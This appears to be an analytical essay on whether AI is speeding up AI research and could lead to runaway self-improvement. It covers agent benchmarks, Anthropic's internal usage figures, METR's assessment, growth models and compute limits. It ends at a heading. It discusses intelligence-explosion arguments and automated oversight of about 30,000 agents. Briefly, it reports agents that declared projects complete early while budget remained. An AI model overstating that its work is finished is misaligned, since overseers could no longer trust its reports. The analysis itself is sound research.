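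A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for self-improvement because a model that can't recognise better work can't select it for training. Epoch's staff study AI rather than build frontier models, so these tasks only partly overlap with those inside an AI company.

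Anthropic reports more encouraging results. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

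The human had chosen badly at each of these moments. At 127 others, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose well nine times in ten, a model that won 64% of the time against bad choices and 20% against good ones would have the better suggestion in about 24% of cases. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they have overtaken researchers.

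### Why agents succeed at some research tasks

The fixed score is part of the explanation. An agent that has one can try hundreds of changes and keep those that help, even if it cannot predict which ones will, but an agent with only a research question must decide what evidence would answer it and when an approach has failed. This fits the contrast between Anthropic's safety experiment and the two rejected papers.

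But the agents did badly on Epoch's invention test, which also had a fixed score, because the strong starting point left little to gain from known techniques. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a corresponding distinction between shallow and deep improvements. Its main example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. AI systems helped with four recent improvements, while earlier human contributions included Muon, a new way of calculating changes to the weights that cut training time by 21%. Lenat gave a similar explanation for EURISKO's weak results in mathematics.

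At least one of the mathematical proofs of 2026 appears to contain a completely new construction, which does not fit this account well. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A proof checker shows exactly whether each step is valid, whereas a training experiment produces a noisy number, and a good idea can look worse than the existing method until it is implemented properly. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that worked because its own first attempts at it failed. Knowing when to persist after a bad result takes judgement, and more computing power helps only if the agent uses it to find out what went wrong.

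### Rival explanations

The agents may not have tried hard enough. In the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available for model fees, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. *InnovatorBench*, which tested earlier models such as GPT-5, also found impatience and poor management of resources. Better training or instructions might fix this. But extra hours would not necessarily have helped, because the agents had already spent dozens of rounds revising papers that needed different experiments.

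Limited computation explains the agents' shortfall better in PostTrainBench than in Epoch's test. In PostTrainBench, the agents had ten hours on one chip, while the official models were built with far more computation. In Epoch's test, the agents had 3,000 chip-hours and used some of them on repeat runs.

An agent's performance can depend heavily on its scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in a general one. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in its native scaffold, and found nearly all the same failures.

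Contamination, where a model has already seen the answer in training, would make agents look better than they are. It may have inflated some results on familiar optimisation problems, for which published tricks exist. It cannot explain the failures on unpublished research, and even the models that had probably seen SDPO did not match it.

The two graders of the rejected papers may have been biased. They were co-authors of the study, had already answered the question in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the work. But the AI reviewers also found serious faults, and Epoch's invention test used measured performance, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

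The small number of cases is a greater weakness. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers and Owen and Bye used one, and both groups mainly tested models that companies have since replaced. Epoch tested newer models in November and still found poor judgement. Measuring how far agents lag behind humans would require many more projects, with human teams working under the same limits.

### What outside tests miss

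Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has three internal models that are better than any it has released. Its staff also have private code, unpublished results and far more computing power than any of these tests provided.

Most of the tests also require the agent to work alone, whereas in a company a researcher can supply the idea, stop a bad experiment after an hour and leave the rest to agents. A system that fails every test of independent research might still make that researcher several times faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's staff gave Sol a large piece of real development work with a fairly vague instruction. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks but did not mention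 it in the model's 81-page technical report.

The tests also leave out some difficulties of company work. An agent in PostTrainBench only has to raise one score on a small model. A change to a commercial model must also preserve the model's other abilities, work at a much larger scale and justify using chips that another team wants. Researchers inside the company can see whether agents' results meet those demands, but outsiders mostly depend on what the company chooses to publish.

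## What has been observed inside AI companies

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how an AI company uses its own models, drawn from code records, staff surveys and a classification of its research work. In November 2026, outside evaluators who had seen the company's internal data added their own assessment. Some figures measure how much of the work AI does, and others measure how fast the models are improving.

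### Counting code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

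The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. But Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it, so much of that 20% is probably Claude's work that the tracing missed, or automatically generated code.

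Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A model may write fifty lines where a person would write twenty, and a line in a throwaway tool counts as much as a line in a training algorithm. The line count is still informative if the code is about as good as before, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that it implies researchers' output has more than doubled.

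Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. That estimate measures effort, which can far exceed the value of the result. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of a person's work.

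The quality of Claude's code is harder to measure than the quantity. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agree. The company also tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. However, another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and it may overlook the same faults as the copy that did the work. The mix of tasks also changes as engineers learn what they can hand over, which may affect the success rate.

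Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. Such figures depend on what a company counts, so this one doesn't establish that Anthropic is ahead. For example, counting every line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool gives a higher figure than counting only code written by agents.

### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March figure at 1%, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, "leads" means Claude can complete most tasks from high-level prompts while people supervise and give direction. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous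 in any area Anthropic measured.

The definition is based on how much instruction Claude needs, not on who makes the important decisions. For example, a researcher might suspect that a flaw in the training data is holding a model back and ask Claude to find and remove it. If Claude did all the work from that one sentence, it would count as leading the work, even though the researcher had the important idea.

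A scale with a few broad categories can also make steady progress look sudden. If Claude's success rate from short prompts rises from 45% to 55% in an area of research, Claude can now complete most tasks there, and the whole area may move from "collaborates" to "leads". If several large areas make that move within a few months, the total for "leads" jumps even though Claude improved only modestly in each. The rise from 1% to 26% is good evidence that people are delegating larger pieces of work, but not that Claude became 26 times better at research.

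People cannot follow all of this work closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. At this scale, people supervise mostly by setting goals, examining results and dealing with whatever the software flags.

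Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgement. In it, the company's best model usually beat researchers' bad choices but not their good ones. The test used real sessions, but nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The Claude model acting as judge had the result of the researcher's choice but had to predict the result of the alternative, so it could easily overrate a plausible suggestion.

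OpenAI describes its progress mainly in terms of milestones. It reported having an automated research intern in 2026, and The Indian Express quotes its claim to be "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Readers can't tell from the two companies' statements which has automated more, because OpenAI's milestones concern what a system can do, while Anthropic's 26% measures what its staff delegate. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish measurements like its own.

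### Staff estimates and the developer trials

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. At Anthropic the answers have risen quickly.

| Period | Model | Who answered | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | 2 times (median) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | About 4 times (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 times |
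| October 2026 | Best unreleased model | Staff in informal Slack polls | About 12 times |

The first row comes from a LessWrong post by wunan, who didn't believe the figure, and the last two from The Indian Express. The groups and questions differed, so the table is only a rough guide to the trend. The March survey asked about the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded tasks they took on only because Claude made them easy. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

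A 2025 randomised trial by METR gives a more specific reason for doubt. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

They had overestimated the benefit by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in March, their reported gain of 4 times would really be about 2.7 times. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge the effect of AI, but an error of that size would not cancel the reported gain. There is also no reason to expect the error to stay the same as tools and tasks change.

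The trial used the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than the agents of 2026. When METR (2026) collected new data with later tools, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The most reliable kind of experiment is becoming harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

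An outside estimate from early 2026 falls between the trial and survey results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. It was published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model in the March survey.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was partly because staff had put little effort into answering, and partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, ten researchers who each produce ideas 12 times as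 fast may still have to share the same chips to test them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, training computation, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of who contributed to which advances.

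METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff shared this view, though they still disagreed among themselves. They had reason to be sceptical at first, because discoveries tend to get harder to make and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Doubling the pace would normally require a remarkable increase in some other factor.

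Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. No single test covers the whole period, since a test that challenged the models of 2024 is too easy for those of 2026. For a related index, Epoch AI fits a model from the theory of examinations, which in its basic form is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

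Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates these values together from many models' results on many questions. Two models given different tests can then be placed on the same scale, as long as overlapping results from other models link the tests. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

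The formula also shows why a test measures improvement poorly once its questions become easy for models. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly 50% of the time, and a model one unit better does so 73% of the time. A model three units above the difficulty is already right 95% of the time, and another unit raises that only to 98%. On a test of 100 such questions, that last unit adds about three correct answers, a difference that chance or a few faulty questions could hide. METR warns that the tests in Anthropic's index are increasingly close to this point.

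Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison assumes that a one-point gain represents about the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is hard to verify.

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

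Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. Anthropic's published estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in scores with Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. A single jump can come from one good idea or one unusually large training run. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because scores kept rising quickly across them after the jump.

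The index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning. A model could improve twice as fast on these tasks while its ability to choose research questions improves at the old rate. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified work, but it also notes evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

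### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, which supplies the other 0.8. If the pace is actually only 1.3 times the old one, the same share means that AI has added about a quarter to the old pace.

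METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. Training computation may still matter, since it was already growing during the earlier period and helped set the pace then, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. The finding also does not rule out a contribution from the computation used to run agents and experiments, which is part of how AI speeds up research.

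Better training methods are a more serious rival explanation. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and it linked the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that approach before AI agents could do much research. Such a method can speed up progress for a year or more as developers work out how to use it. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later.

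Observation inside one company can't fully separate these causes. Anthropic's models, methods, computing power and staff all changed together between 2024 and 2026, and there is no otherwise identical company without AI to compare it with. In the developer trial, METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, so it could attribute the difference in time to AI. No company is likely to withhold AI from half of its research teams for a year to get an equally clear answer. METR's 80% figure is therefore a judgement based on the timing, the lack of other sufficient causes and what researchers said about their work.

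Those researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though some researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with the 26% figure, since Claude was not fully autonomous in that work either. Agents' failures in tests of independent research therefore do not contradict METR's estimate.

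### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and which conclusions depended on the removed material. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

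Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

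METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but outsiders cannot recalculate it from the published data.

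### Whether the gains are compounding

A doubled pace is not yet evidence of runaway improvement, because it could be a one-time speedup. If the index rose by 10 points a year before coding agents arrived and by 20 points a year afterwards, AI would have made research permanently faster, but the yearly gain would have stopped growing. If improvement compounded, the models produced by faster research would speed up research again, and the yearly gains might be 10, 20, 30 and 45 points. The two sequences are the same in the first year after the change, and Anthropic's fast period had lasted only about a year when METR measured it.

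A few findings suggest compounding. Some of the growth rates that METR examined had risen further in recent months. Staff estimates doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, although METR gives these little weight. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 when newer models are included also suggests compounding, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

METR also looked for limits that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power for training and experiments, or better algorithms, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It is not confident in that assessment because its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, which is a weaker claim than saying it has begun.

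### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy applies whether the company observes or expects such a doubling, and that crossing the threshold calls for further safety measures. The company's position on the threshold changed within three months.

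In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning given this uncertainty, and METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

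Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it made its next statements in filings for investors. In early November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

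## What runaway improvement would require

The pace of improvement will keep rising only if each gain speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but we can't tell from that estimate whether the pace will keep rising.

A model can improve itself, even recursively, without causing runaway improvement. A model trained on its own majority-vote answers may improve without getting better at training models, and AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was recursive but too small to make the next saving noticeably quicker. Progress can also accelerate without any recursion, for example if companies start buying chips faster.

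Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even when nobody adds researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Replacing every researcher with AI would not guarantee this acceleration. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity in a finite time in the equations.

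### Chalmers's premises and Yudkowsky's question

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
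2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". Defeaters include a disaster, a decision to stop, or a lack of interest in continuing. Premise 2 depends on people building AI by a method they can extend. Better algorithms and more training qualify, but making an exact copy of a human brain might not teach anyone how to build a better one.

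Premise 3 requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the gains compound without limit. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each machine still builds a better one, but capability levels off about 21% above that of the first machine.

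The central question of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is what return a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in improving itself. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. According to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he drew his evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Such a wide range shows how little this kind of evidence could narrow the estimate. Later researchers have tried to measure the return in AI research itself.

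### A growth model

Most of them use a model that economists developed for technological progress in general. Let A be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour and g the rate at which the software improves:

g = c L^λ A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers trying the same ideas or getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. With β = 0.4, doubling the quality of the software cuts the rate of progress by 24% if the number of researchers stays the same.

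While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose AI systems take over all of it, on a fixed set of chips, and measure A so that software twice as good does twice as much research on those chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g = c′ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

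With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last. Ten doublings multiply the quality by about a thousand. If the first takes a month, all ten take just under six months, and the tenth takes nine days. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight months, so some limit missing from it must eventually stop the process. With β = 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling is about 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings then take 20 months, and the tenth takes three and a half months.

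Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through a case with r = 0.7, no duplicated effort and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but the starting pace may matter more in the first year.

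### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software has improved at a steady rate while the research workforce grew, the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r from recent figures. The work that a given amount of computing can do has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives r = 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates, including those in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI.

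| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, while hardware was growing | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, adjusted for fixed hardware | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Mainly computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
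| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Nearly all the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether fully automated research would accelerate. The measurements behind them are also weak. Headcounts include people who do no research, and a company's staff numbers do not account for the ideas it takes from universities and competitors. The rate of software improvement is even less certain. Tadepalli's four sources include estimates of about 3.2-fold a year and about 9% a year.

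The low figure comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model accounted for a factor of 2,700, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that would have helped equally at any size. If this is right, much of the progress credited to researchers depended on ever larger computers, and software might improve far more slowly on a fixed set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy possibility, that researchers looked for ideas suited to large models because the models were growing.

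Tadepalli accounts for the fact that AI research consists of many different tasks, which a single r leaves out. A million mediocre programmers can't replace one person who knows which experiment to run. In his model, runaway improvement requires AI to keep taking over more of the tasks, or the work left to humans will hold up progress. AI must also keep needing less compute for the tasks it already does, so that the same chips can cover the growing amount of work.

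He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability. His finding that the cost of running AI was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws is more useful, because companies could measure and publish that cost. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which would make runaway improvement less likely, and the possibility of an AI with better research judgement than any human, which would make it more likely.

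In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research output by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if staff were right in reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, that would average only 9% per point. This is good evidence that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain acceleration over the period as a whole, but poor evidence about its strength now, because the average includes early models that contributed almost nothing to research.

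### How far and how fast it could go

Davidson and Houlden estimate how large an intelligence explosion would be if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They assume that automation would first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could then improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits. They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and their estimate of the distance to the limits is largely guesswork.

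Each new generation of models also has to be trained, which currently takes months. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Capability would grow more slowly, since the part of a gain used to save time can't also go into a larger model. If useful training runs can't become much shorter, their length will limit the pace of improvement, however good the researchers are.

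### When experiments run short of compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not add chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. A standard formula for combining labour L with experiment compute K, giving the two equal weight, is

research input = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

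At σ = 0.5 this becomes 1 / (1/(2K) + 1/(2L)). When both inputs are 1, research input is 1. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term 1/(2L) vanishes and research input approaches 2. An endless supply of AI researchers would therefore only double research input, and with λ = 0.6 progress would be only 52% faster.

| Elasticity | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
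|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Small differences in the elasticity have large effects. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, examines an elasticity of 0.83, at which unlimited labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The speed of progress would still be limited, but years of progress could take place before anyone reached that limit.

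In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, computing and labour are probably good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough to remove the bottleneck.

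They then measured compute in near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the company's biggest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because a unit of computation got much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster. Companies bought a lot more computation as its price fell relative to the cost of staff. They also kept paying for frontier-sized experiments even though these became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that their staff could not replace those experiments.

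Neither estimate is strong evidence. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, and they acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute was used outside the final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89 in one check that calculated compute prices differently.

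The disagreement is over whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic advances that help large models most are the ones that take the most compute to find and test. A good enough AI researcher might still learn more from each experiment by catching design errors in advance and stopping failing ones early.

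### Amdahl's law

A simpler limit applies to any job with several parts. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose that 10% of AI research, measured by time, cannot be sped up. If the rest becomes 10 times as fast, the whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. If the rest becomes 100 times as fast, the whole becomes 9.2 times as fast, and it can never become more than 10 times as fast.

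At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, and staff have come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The company also argues that even if people keep setting the direction of research, automating the rest implies "compounding acceleration". But under Amdahl's law, if setting the direction takes a fixed 5% of the work, research can become at most 20 times as fast, which would be an enormous but one-time speedup.

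For gains to keep compounding, the share of the work that nobody can speed up has to keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. Amdahl's law therefore limits what any fixed set of abilities can achieve, but it doesn't rule out runaway improvement in which those abilities keep widening.

Improvement may also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two components, only one of which AI can improve. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls as the other component comes to account for most of the cost. Some components also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

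### What Anthropic's code output implies

Thomas Kwa applied the same reasoning in reverse, using the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic to estimate the change in a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, code and other work contribute equally to research, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Eight times the code then multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

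The estimated rise in total output hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the two replace each other poorly, so researchers whose coding gets faster move their time to the other work. An eightfold rise in code then implies that coding became 23 times as fast, and the time saved raises total output about 2.7-fold. At an elasticity of 2, researchers put more of their time into code, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same eightfold rise, and total output rises about 2.9-fold.

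Line counts can overstate progress because the added code may be wordier or less useful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's new code is 1.5 times as wordy as the old and half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has increased about 2.7-fold and a researcher's output only 1.6-fold. Kwa thinks a gain of about 2.5 times is reasonable, but some of his colleagues disagree.

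Even 2.8 times the output per researcher would not make research 2.8 times as fast, because compute did not grow with it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb under which overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. The forecaster Benjamin Todd made more cautious estimates in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, putting the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times and the effect on overall progress at about 1.2 times. Both calculations estimate the boost at one moment, not whether r exceeds 1.

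### Chollet, Thorstad and Lambert

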